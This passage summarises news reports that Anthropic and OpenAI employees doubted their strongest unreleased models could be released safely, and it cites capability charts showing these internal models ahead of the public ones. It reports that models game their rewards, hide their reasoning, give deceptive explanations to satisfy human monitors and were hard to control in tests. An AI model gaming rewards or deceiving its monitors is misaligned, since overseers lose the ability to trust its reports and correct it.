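On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the employees' two main worries were that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some of the most advanced models had reportedly given deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased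 Models Are Too* adds that the systems had been difficult and at times impossible to control in tests.

Some of these employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That seems right, because a company's own research agents may be able to access its code and computers in ways that no customer can.

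Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of exactly how capable or deceptive the models are, but Kaplan's data support the claim that Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. 机器之心 reports that his charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. METR's October review covered the models Anthropic had in July, so its conclusion that capability was limited may not apply to any of the three.
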